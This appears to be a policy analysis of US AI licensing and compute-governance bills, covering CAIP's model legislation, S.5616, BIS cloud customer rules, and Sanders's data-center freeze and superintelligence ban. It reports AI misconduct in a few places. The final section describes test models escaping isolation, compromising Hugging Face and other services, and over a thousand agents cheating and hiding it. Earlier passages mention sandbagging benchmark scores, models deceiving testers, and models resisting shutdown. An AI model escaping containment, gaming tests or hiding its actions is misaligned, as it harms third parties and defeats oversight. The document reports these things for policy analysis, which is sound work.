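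The panel has 60 days to approve the application, approve it with conditions, ask for revisions or reject it. The drafters anticipated that the agency might lack the staff to meet this deadline, in which case the lab would have to wait.

A lab that loses can appeal to a permanent board, which may reconsider the whole question, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, since the worst mistake here would be approving a dangerous model. Criminal defendants get extra chances because the worst mistake a criminal court can make is convicting an innocent person. According to Robins, the bill does give a second agency official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough, although confidentiality rules could hinder the challenge.

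A lab with a training permit would still need permits to keep the model's weights and to deploy the model, so it could spend heavily on an approved training run and then not be allowed to sell the model. If the lab also owned its chips and applied for one permit at a time, it could wait 240 days in total even if the agency met every deadline.

### What the owner of the chips must do

Microsoft's 2023 plan would also have licensed both data centers and highly capable models, but it was vague about how operators should check their customers. Under CAIP's bill, a data center's owner has to show how it will identify its customers and control what they do, protect its systems from hackers, and prevent chip theft before it can get a hardware permit. The owner has to apply again if the data center expands substantially.

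The bill would also have the government track "high-performance" AI hardware. Owners would have to register their chips and report when the chips changed hands. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to define which hardware counts. Without a definition, a university with a few dozen good chips could not tell from the text whether it had to register them.

The bill comes close to a license check but does not clearly require one. Holders of model weights would get credit for limiting access to people with the proper permits. For hardware, the bill refers more vaguely to "customer controls", which could mean refusing a developer that has no training permit or only monitoring it. The agency could require refusal by making it a condition of the hardware permit, and a cloud company that knowingly broke that condition would be committing a felony.

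The agency could also compare its files with cloud providers' records. Developers of medium-concern systems would name their cloud provider in the training plans they registered, and the provider would know its customers. A large training run that appeared in the provider's records but not in the agency's files would be a good reason to investigate.

The 2024 bill requires permission before training and again before release. Suppliers have to know their customers, at least if they want a good score. The conditions the agency sets determine whether suppliers must turn away unlicensed developers and what the punishment is.

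### Prison terms and emergency powers

The felonies carry 10 to 25 years in prison. They include training a model after the agency rejects the application, knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit, knowingly lying on an application, and failing to take available steps to obey an emergency order. By comparison, export law sets a maximum of 20 years for willfully shipping chips without a license, and S.2938, the later bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, relies on fines.

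Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is only a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year in prison plus fines. Training one after a permit is denied carries at least ten years, so a developer determined to go ahead would be better off never applying. Mowshowitz disliked this incentive. He also objected that deliberately lowering a model's benchmark scores to avoid scrutiny is a misdemeanor, even though a developer could do it to keep a high-concern system in the medium tier and avoid needing a permit. Both mistakes would be easy to fix. He was less troubled by the long prison sentences because most of the felonies require prosecutors to prove that the person knew what they were doing.

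The bill would also expose developers to civil lawsuits under strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It makes an exception for genuine errors, but developers couldn't defend themselves by arguing that they released the model as open source or didn't foresee that it would be misaligned.

The emergency powers would affect suppliers most directly. The president could declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware, or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action "consistent with this statutory scheme" that the agency's head considered necessary to address an imminent major risk. A cloud company might have to cut off a customer with valid permits, and an executive who refused could go to prison.

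Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency but asked what else a president should do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, since Congress could take too long to pass a law. That is a good reason for a power to stop a particular project quickly, but a weaker reason for a general moratorium of up to a year, which would also stop companies whose systems had nothing to do with the emergency. According to Mowshowitz's review, Gladstone's version would let a company sue for its economic losses if the emergency action turned out to be unjustified.

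### Objections to the drafting

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional prior restraint, an objection that would apply to almost any form of AI licensing. Other objections concern how CAIP wrote this bill, and redrafting could address some of them.

The scoring system gives officials broad discretion. The bill lists what they should consider but sets no passing score, so a lab could do well on every item and still not know whether it would get a permit. Since reputation counts, officials could favor established companies or punish people the administration dislikes. Mowshowitz gave the example of Elon Musk and wanted to turn more of the items into firm requirements. But he thought a determined lab could easily get around any purely technical rules, and that rules strict enough to prevent this would burden everyone else more.

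The case for firm requirements is stronger for hardware than for models. Engineers know how to secure a building and verify a customer's identity, and an inspector can check whether a company has done both. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a frontier model is "robustly aligned". A better draft might set fixed standards for data centers and keep discretion for models, where it is harder to avoid.

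The 10^24 threshold also drew criticism for being too low. It is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order and would have applied to models well below the 2024 frontier. Mowshowitz thought it should be higher, although he had suggested 10^24 as the start of the equivalent tier in his post on the Gladstone plan. The number matters less than it may seem, because crossing it brings registration and monthly tests rather than a permit requirement. A commenter on the Gladstone post also argued for starting low, because developers need less compute to build a model of the same ability as algorithms improve, and regulators rarely lower a threshold once they have set it.

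CAIP's bill requires the agency to review its thresholds for high-concern systems every September and to fix any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz argued that it should also require the agency to relax thresholds that are no longer necessary. Without that, the review would tend to make the rules stricter each year, even where experience had shown that a class of models was harmless.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem. A developer that has published its weights can't trace who uses them, keep them out of certain countries, stop people from modifying them, or shut them down. Users can also train away any alignment the model had. By Mowshowitz's count, such a model fails five of the eight original considerations for deployment. Yet the bill forbids automatic decisions about open models and asks officials to weigh their benefits "fairly" against their risks.

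He found this incoherent and thought the bill should simply ban open weights above the high-concern line. If a model is dangerous enough to need monitoring and a shutdown plan, it makes little sense to approve a release that makes both impossible. But the bill also counts a system as high-concern just for being near the frontier, and the danger from those models may be hypothetical. Developers of open models could fairly complain that the scoring treats their models as dangerous before the agency has determined whether they are. Open models below the line would not need a permit.

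Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, singled out the severability clause, which governs what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. He described it as almost literally claiming that AI is too scary for the Constitution to apply. The clause includes a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm", and it keeps the rest of the law in force except where that would be "counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. Mowshowitz noted that this is weaker than a standard clause, since it would sometimes let a court strike down more.

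The last part oddly directs courts to amend an unconstitutional provision rather than strike it, so that the provision reduces risk as far as the Constitution permits. Mittelsteadt exaggerated, because the clause keeps courts within constitutional limits. But American judges generally leave rewriting laws to Congress, and Mowshowitz, who liked the idea, conceded that the legal system does not allow it by default. The instruction would probably have had little effect other than to give opponents a passage to quote.

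Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read, but his objection to its rulemaking section was better founded. When Congress formally rejects an agency's rule, the agency normally can't issue it again in substantially the same form. CAIP's bill would treat a rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^25 operations, for instance, the agency could issue a new rule with a threshold of 8 × 10^24. The agency could also skip the usual waiting period for a new rule by declaring that the delay would be a major security risk. Mowshowitz defended skipping the wait because Congress could still reject the rule afterwards, but he agreed with Chilson about the 20% provision and wanted to delete it.

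The same section would make it harder for courts to undo stricter rules. A judge could weaken a rule that tightened a definition or scoring standard only with "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A company would find it very difficult to prove that no such risk exists, especially in a dispute over a model that nobody has trained yet. The section would therefore leave few effective checks on how strict the agency became.

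Jeremiah Johnson, also a critic, dismissed the bill as incompetent. Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance with experience in political causes outside AI to read it without hearing his opinion first. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but had one large objection, which was that Congress should put the work in an existing agency because a new one would take too long to build and struggle with enforcement.

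### The 2025 version

On April 29, 2025, CAIP released a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the developer of a frontier system would now need private, independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, described this as "putting a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems".

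This would relieve the agency of much of the technical work, which suits a government that struggles to hire AI scientists. It would also give developers a clearer idea of what they must produce to get a permit. But officials could still ask for more, and much would depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Woodrow Hartzog warned the Senate in 2023 that companies turn audits into box-checking, a warning that applies much more to this version than to the first.

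The new bill covers far fewer developers. It exempts those that spend less than $1 billion on training and makers of narrow AI with limited uses. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, or 700 times the level at which the 2024 bill began to require registration. This would address the complaint about low thresholds. But a dollar threshold becomes looser over time, because the same money buys more computing each year and better algorithms get more out of each operation. A developer could build steadily more capable models without ever reaching $1 billion.

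The 2025 text also defines a "high-performance AI chip", a "major AI hardware cluster" and a "high-compute AI developer", the kind of detail that Mowshowitz had found lacking in the first version. Defining the hardware separately from the developer makes it possible to regulate a data center no matter who rents it. The agency could change all three definitions by regulation, for example when better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and one of its deputy heads would have the job of keeping up with the technology. S.2938, by contrast, requires Congress to approve any new definition.

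The Center for AI Policy replaced the scored plans of 2024 for data centers with minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and know-your-customer checks. Owners can prepare more easily for a minimum standard than for a score with no passing mark. The group's summary of the emergency powers also includes compensation for innocent parties, which could matter a lot to a cloud company that lost customers because of a government order.

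The change in permits could weaken any license check. CAIP's announcement describes permits only for deployment. If developers no longer need a permit for training, a cloud company has none to check when a customer rents chips for a frontier training run. The company would know who the customer was, but the auditors and the agency would decide about the model later.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the new version "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but also "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. Like the group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it argues that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with catastrophic risks themselves. The group was still willing to help congressional offices write a compromise or take up a single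 part of the bill. The data-center standards alone would create know-your-customer rules but no licensing requirement.

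## The 2024 Romney-Reed bill on data centers, cloud customers and model release

A Senate bill included know-your-customer rules without a license before the Center for AI Policy published its 2025 text. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and three colleagues introduced the bill, S.5616, in December 2024. It would have made chip sellers and cloud companies identify their foreign customers and let the Commerce Department forbid the release of a dangerous model, but nobody would have needed permission to train or release a model. Four of the same senators had proposed a license eight months earlier.

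### The license in the April framework

On April 16, 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) sent a letter containing a two-page framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. The framework addressed only the risk that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. It covered future models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four fields.

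A developer would have to pass an evaluation and "obtain a license" before releasing such a model. The license would be tiered, so officials could approve a low-risk model for open-source release and limit a riskier one to vetted customers or restricted public use. They would consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. If the government did not respond, the developer could not release the model. Training would require only advance notice.

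Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would report large purchases or heavy usage to the regulator. They would also vet their customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons", which implies that they would vet American customers too. A regulator could have checked the suppliers' reports against the developers' notices, as under the Center for AI Policy's bill. The framework did not require suppliers to refuse any customer.

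The senators left open who would run the system. Their options included the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, and an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers. S.5616 ended up proposing something closer to the power to block such takeovers than to the license the framework described.

### The power to prohibit a release

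Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined the original four senators in introducing S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary.

The office would have a year to design an evaluation for models above 10^26 operations. A developer planning a release would run the evaluation itself and send the office the results with a written notice. The under secretary could then choose to open a review of up to 90 days. Officials would score the results against a standard rubric, ask for any further material they needed, and decide whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. The bill added radiological risks to the four risks in the framework.

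If the remaining risk to national security was too high, the under secretary could prohibit the release. The office would have to notify the developer within five days of finishing the review and explain the decision. The developer could then submit new material and get a second review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each stage would take up to 90 days, so a developer that lost at every stage could spend about nine months. Because the Secretary is the under secretary's boss, the appeal would be less independent than one to the permanent appeals board in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

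S.5616 drops the framework's tiers. It lets the under secretary prohibit a release but has no express provision for approving a model for vetted customers only. A developer could propose a limited release when it asked for a second review, and a sensible official would probably consider it. But the only written options are a ban or no ban, so officials might be reluctant to act against a model that is dangerous only in the wrong hands.

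The definition of a covered model also requires that the model be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this would exclude every unreleased model, including the ones the review is for. A court would probably reject that reading because it defeats the main purpose of the bill, and take the phrase to mean models intended for American users. Even then, a lab that trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal use could argue that it never had a covered model and so never had to follow the office's safety and security standards.

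### Whether a developer would have to wait

S.5616 does not expressly require a developer to hold a model back during the review. The ban on deployment applies only to a model that the under secretary has already prohibited. Under the bill's plain wording, a developer could submit its notice and test results one day and release the model the next. The criminal penalty would not apply, because the under secretary would not yet have prohibited the model.

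The sponsors almost certainly did not want that, since they called the process a "pre-deployment review" and gave officials 90 days for it. The Secretary of Commerce could fix the problem by regulation, because the bill lets the Secretary set "timelines" for developers' duties, which include giving notice. A rule requiring notice 100 days before release would leave time for the whole review. A developer might argue in court that Congress had chosen not to impose a waiting period, but setting the date by which notice is due is close to the ordinary meaning of a timeline.

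The 90 days begin when the under secretary accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. If the Secretary's rule counted from acceptance, officials could also extend the wait by returning notices as incomplete. If the rule instead counted from filing and officials did nothing, the developer could release its model once the period ended. Even a waiting period would therefore not turn this blocking power into a license.

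The lack of a waiting period matters most for open-weight models. If a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, a later prohibition would presumably force it to cut off its users. But if a lab posted a model's weights the day after sending its notice, the office would have nothing useful left to prohibit, even if its review later found that the model could help someone build a weapon.

### What compute suppliers would have to do

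S.5616 puts duties on three kinds of compute supplier, and a large cloud company could fall into more than one.

| Supplier | Who is covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Sellers of chips and computers in four export-control categories, which include advanced AI chips | Apply know-your-customer standards to foreign customers and report on doing so |
| IaaS provider | Anyone offering cloud processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software | Apply the same standards to foreign customers and report on doing so |
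| Data-center owner | Owners of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second | Report the site's location and the owner's name |

The office would write the know-your-customer standards within a year. At a minimum, suppliers would have to collect a foreign customer's name, its IP address, if any, where it will use the product, and information about who ultimately owns it. They would also have to keep the records, protect private and proprietary information, and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. These requirements don't depend on the size of the purchase, so a foreign bakery renting a small server for its website would be covered unless the office wrote lighter standards for small accounts.

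The data-center duty has a very high threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. The owner would not have to report how many chips the building holds, who rents them, or what they are running.

The bill creates no license, so suppliers would have none to check. An American lab could rent 100,000 chips from an American cloud company for a run far above 10^26 operations, and the bill would require no know-your-customer record of the rental. Under the framework, suppliers would have reported heavy usage to the regulator, and developers would have notified it before training. S.5616 drops both requirements. The lab would still have to follow the office's standards for safety testing and for protecting its model weights, and report that it had done so, but the bill does not require that report before training begins.

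Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. For breaking any other part of the bill, including the suppliers' duties, the under secretary "shall" impose a fine of up to $1 million a day. The under secretary would therefore have to fine a cloud company that ignored the know-your-customer standards for 30 days, but could choose any amount up to $30 million. In S.2938, by contrast, $1 million a day is the minimum.

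The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. At $2 an hour for each chip, $50 million would rent 10,000 chips for about three and a half months, so the office could not do much large-scale testing of its own. The bill instead leaves developers to run the evaluations. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, and eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each have to lend it at least one employee. That staff might be enough to review the handful of frontier models released each year, but supervising every seller of advanced chips and every cloud company with foreign customers would be a much bigger job.

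### The Commerce Department's rule for cloud customers

The know-your-customer standards resemble a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. That rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was meant to carry out orders from two presidents. Trump's order, signed on January 19, 2021, targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on AI training and rules for foreign resellers of American cloud services.

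Each cloud company would have had to write a customer identification program and collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and IP addresses to work out which customers were foreign. It would have to verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, defined as people who control a customer or own at least 25% of it. The company could use documents or other methods, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who each person was. It would keep the records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it.

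The ownership check closes a gap in S.5616. Under the bill, a company incorporated in Delaware is a US person even if a foreign company owns all of it. A Chinese developer could set up an American subsidiary, rent chips through it, and fall outside the know-your-customer standards. The Commerce proposal would at least require the cloud company to look for foreign individuals behind the account.

A cloud company would also have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model was large and could help with cyberattacks. The report would include the estimated number of operations, expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected its model weights. A company that deliberately avoided learning what its customer was doing would still count as knowing. In one of BIS's examples, an American firm invests in a foreign developer and provides part of the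 investment as credits for its own computing. If the firm has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model, it has to file a report. BIS left the compute threshold for a later notice.

The proposal came closer than S.5616 to making suppliers refuse customers. Each company's program had to cover what would happen when verification failed, such as refusing to open the account or monitoring it more closely. The Secretary of Commerce could also order cloud companies to refuse or restrict accounts from a foreign person or country with a record of malicious cyber activity. Unlike a license check, such an order would not restrict other customers. Under the emergency powers law behind the proposal, violators could face civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction and, for willful violations, up to 20 years in prison.

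The comment period ended on April 29, 2024, and the rule appears never to have become final. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still described it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had ordered the training reports and the reseller rules. But the identity checks are based on his own 2021 order, so his administration could revive them without adopting any of Biden's AI policy.

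BIS has since used export controls to address foreign customers. Its November 2026 rule covers chips for data centers that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. To comply, an operator must find out where its customers and their parent companies are headquartered, so the rule in effect imposes a know-your-customer requirement on some data centers.

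### The sponsors' case for a narrow bill

The senators argued that the government should concentrate on the worst risks and otherwise leave a successful industry alone. In their April letter, they cited testimony from Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told another Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. A witness at a separate hearing had warned that the government might lack the authority to respond. The senators also wanted to preserve the United States' lead over foreign adversaries and avoid new rules that would shut out new companies.

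The senators conceded that a determined person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they saw a risk in a single tool that gathers it for people with no expertise. S.5616 accounts for this by having officials compare what someone could do with the model against a "baseline", defined as what the same person could do without any covered model. Under this test, a chatbot that only repeated a chemistry textbook would pass.

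The baseline is flawed, however, because even after a model above 10^26 operations became freely available, every new model would still be compared with a world in which none existed. Officials could then prohibit a model that added nothing to what a would-be attacker could already download. The power is discretionary, so they would not have to use it, but the developer would have little in the text to rely on if they did.

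Limiting the review to weapons makes it much more manageable. Government laboratories already employ experts on pathogens and nuclear material. Testing whether a model helps a novice through a particular step is also easier than testing for the harm to civil liberties and labor markets that S.2938 also covers. S.5616 bars the under secretary from requiring tests for other risks, which guards against the office continually expanding its grounds for intervention.

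The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on the danger that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the framework but asked the senators to also cover AI systems that people cannot control, which could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning users. The bill did not adopt this suggestion, so a model that resisted being shut down would pass the review if it was no help with weapons or cyberattacks. The closest provision is a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", due within three years and then every two years, but it would give the office no power to act on the findings.

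Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised S.5616 as the first comprehensive legislation on AI's existential risks and "a bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress. "Comprehensive" overstates the bill's scope, since it leaves out loss of control. The bill was bipartisan, and its narrow subject probably helped, because members who disagree about bias, jobs or copyright can still agree about the danger of chemical weapons.

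The bill as drafted is harder on new companies than its sponsors hoped. It counts anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as its developer, even if the change is not substantial. A start-up that made small adjustments to a large open-weight model and sold the result would have to run the office's evaluation, give notice, and meet the same cybersecurity standards as OpenAI. S.2938 has a similar provision but limits it to substantial modifications, which is the better rule.

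### Privacy and cost

Most objections to the suppliers' duties were responses to the Commerce proposal and its preliminary notice of 2021. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the think tank ITIF shared the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. Earlier commenters had warned that skilled attackers would get around identity checks and that honest foreign customers might move to foreign clouds.

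The privacy problem affects Americans too, because a cloud company cannot know which customers are foreign until it has asked all of them for information. That is why BIS wanted basic details from everyone. S.5616 requires records only on foreign persons, but suppliers would still have to ask every customer to identify them. The privacy concern is partly answered by the fact that cloud companies normally ask for an email address and a payment method anyway. BIS also decided against requiring national identification numbers, and it told companies to let only employees who need the records see them. Those limits are reasonable, but a store of names, payment details and IP addresses would still attract thieves and government requests unrelated to AI.

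BIS estimated the total cost at between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be very useful. The upper figure assumes that all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country also sell cloud services, which BIS thought unlikely. Other assumptions look too low. BIS allowed about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, to check each new account, and assumed at most 1,000 such accounts per company each year. A cloud company that opened a million foreign accounts would spend $39 million on these checks alone, although automated checks would presumably be cheaper.

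BIS offered exemptions to companies with good security programs. It refused to exempt small companies as a class, because attackers could move to them. That reasoning holds for a hacker who needs one cheap server for a week, but not for frontier training, which needs thousands of chips for months. A know-your-customer rule written only for AI could cover frontier training runs while exempting every account below some large amount of compute, which would spare nearly all customers. The April framework limited its supplier duties to large amounts of hardware in this way, but S.5616 did not.

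## Bills that would freeze data centers or AI development until federal review exists

The Romney-Reed bill would have let companies build as many data centers as they liked while officials reviewed their models. In 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed requiring federal permission before companies add more computing power. His first bill would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress requires federal approval of AI products. His second, with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would stop work on the most advanced models until a new federal department is ready to judge them.

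### The data-center freeze

Sanders introduced S.4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill treats all the buildings and equipment on connected sites under common control as one data center, so a company could not escape a size limit by splitting a campus among its subsidiaries.

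A site counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts, whatever its computers are doing, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the kind of equipment that AI chips need, either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. A big liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would therefore fall under the freeze, and a smaller site might too if it trained AI models.

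Twenty megawatts is small by current standards. It would power about 16,000 chips at about 1.25 kilowatts each, the power use per chip in Amazon's 2024 cluster. If those chips were H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, they would take about six months to complete 10^26 operations. By comparison, S.5616 would have required owners to report a site only if it had around 100,000 H100s or more.

From the day of enactment, the bill would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center. It offers no compensation to owners of half-finished sites. It doesn't define "upgrading" either. Replacing a dead chip with an identical one is presumably a repair, but installing a faster chip might count as an upgrade, and even installing a cleaner cooling system could.

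The freeze would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met certain conditions. The laws would have to require the government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure they are safe and effective and do not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and ensure that the public shares in AI companies' wealth. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

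A licensing law like the Blumenthal-Hawley plan would therefore not be enough to end the freeze, because the plan had nothing on wages or electricity. The new law would also have to say expressly that the freeze was over. Legally, this requirement matters more than the others, because Congress can always repeal its own laws and could end the freeze in one sentence without meeting any other condition. The list therefore serves more as a starting point for negotiation than as a binding test.

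Under S.4214, the Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites, and make future permits depend on compliance. The permit condition would have little effect during the freeze, when nobody could lawfully build, and local governments issue many of the permits a data center needs. The bill sets no fine or prison term, so the government would presumably have to ask a court to stop a builder who ignored the freeze.

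The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on the energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and financing of every AI data center, including existing ones. The reports would not cover who rents the chips or what is being trained on them. LegisLetter's undated entry, *S. 4214* (2026), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee.

### The export ban

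S.4214 would also ban exports of computing hardware, from chips to networking equipment, for use in AI data centers or large-scale AI work in any country without laws comparable to those Sanders wants for the United States. Current export controls on AI chips focus on China and other rivals. This ban would also cover Britain and Japan unless they passed similar laws, and the bill includes no licensing exceptions.

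Probably no country would qualify on the first day. The European Union's AI Act, for example, regulates models but does not require union labor at data centers. The Commerce Department might interpret "comparable" broadly and accept any country that approves AI products before release, but the bill's text does not clearly allow it to ignore the other conditions.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban would also prevent American companies from avoiding the freeze by shipping new chips to a site abroad, such as one in Norway. Together, the ban and the freeze would hurt chip makers, who could hardly sell a new AI chip for a data center anywhere.

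### Who would still have computing power

Sanders's bill, S.4214, would withhold new computing power from everyone, even developers with perfect safety records, but leave existing chips alone. It would not require cloud companies to identify their customers, so they could rent all their existing chips to developers unknown to the government. A license check would require cloud companies to refuse unlicensed developers even when chips were idle, but would let them build as many data centers as they liked for licensed ones.

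Amazon's existing New Carlisle site alone, at about 1,037 megawatts, could power roughly 830,000 chips at 1.25 kilowatts each. If all were H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half days. The freeze would therefore not stop anyone from training a frontier model now, but over time it would make it impossible to keep doubling training compute every six months.

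The freeze would also favor whoever already has chips, even though the bill is aimed at "Big Tech oligarchs". A start-up would have to rent from the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power or from their smaller rivals, presumably at rising prices.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's second bill would restrict the models themselves. He and Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, with a short summary. Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that there was no full text. The text followed on September 23. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that they introduced the bill that day, though Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as still unnumbered.

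*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also included any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The act would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system.

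The word "match" set a low threshold for the ban. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reasons as well as people do. If he was right, the bill as first described would have banned a product already on sale and required the new agency to supervise its destruction.

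The published text is narrower. By Stan's account, a system now qualifies only if it outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Which systems qualify would still depend heavily on whether a court compared them with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference matters because developers have already caught models deceiving people in tests, so an outright ban on the capacity to deceive could cover models in everyday use.

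Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in S.2938. GPT-4, a 2023 model, exceeded that threshold, so developers could not train an equivalent model the same way. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by not hiring staff for the department.

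Stan reports that after the pause, a company would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. This is a license in the full sense, because a company could not build a model without a charter, or release a finished one if the department did not respond. The charter system would satisfy S.4214's condition on approving products but would not by itself end the data-center freeze.

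Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the September 3 summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The trade publication MeriTalk describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Prosecutors might hesitate to use it against Google, whose search engine and email service would have nothing to do with a forbidden training run.

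Neither Stan nor Roll Call describes any duty on chip sellers or cloud companies to identify customers or check for charters. The sponsors' summary mentions export controls, but only as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad. A cloud company that also sells access to AI models might need a charter as a seller of AI. A cloud company that knowingly rented out chips for a forbidden run might be punished, since the summary's penalties apply to anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pause. But without routine reports from suppliers, the department would depend heavily on whistleblowers and developers to learn that a run was under way.

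### Khanna's plan to certify models

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, posted a five-step plan that did not include a freeze. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the plan called for certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency. The certificate would be a license if companies could not release a model without it. Developers could continue training models, and data-center owners could continue building, while officials decided.

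By the end of September, Khanna had moved closer to Sanders. He was planning a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The bill would freeze one line of research rather than all advanced development, but self-improvement would be hard to define. Programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, so a loose definition could cover much of their ordinary work.

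### The sponsors' reasons and the escapes of July 2026

In March, Sanders based his case largely on warnings from AI leaders. The findings in S.4214 quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too. The bill would freeze American construction without meeting that condition. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors mainly argued that Congress was far behind and that a freeze would give it time to write federal safeguards.

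By September they could point to real incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other services. According to Axios, more than a thousand AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were looking for the answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office stressed in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

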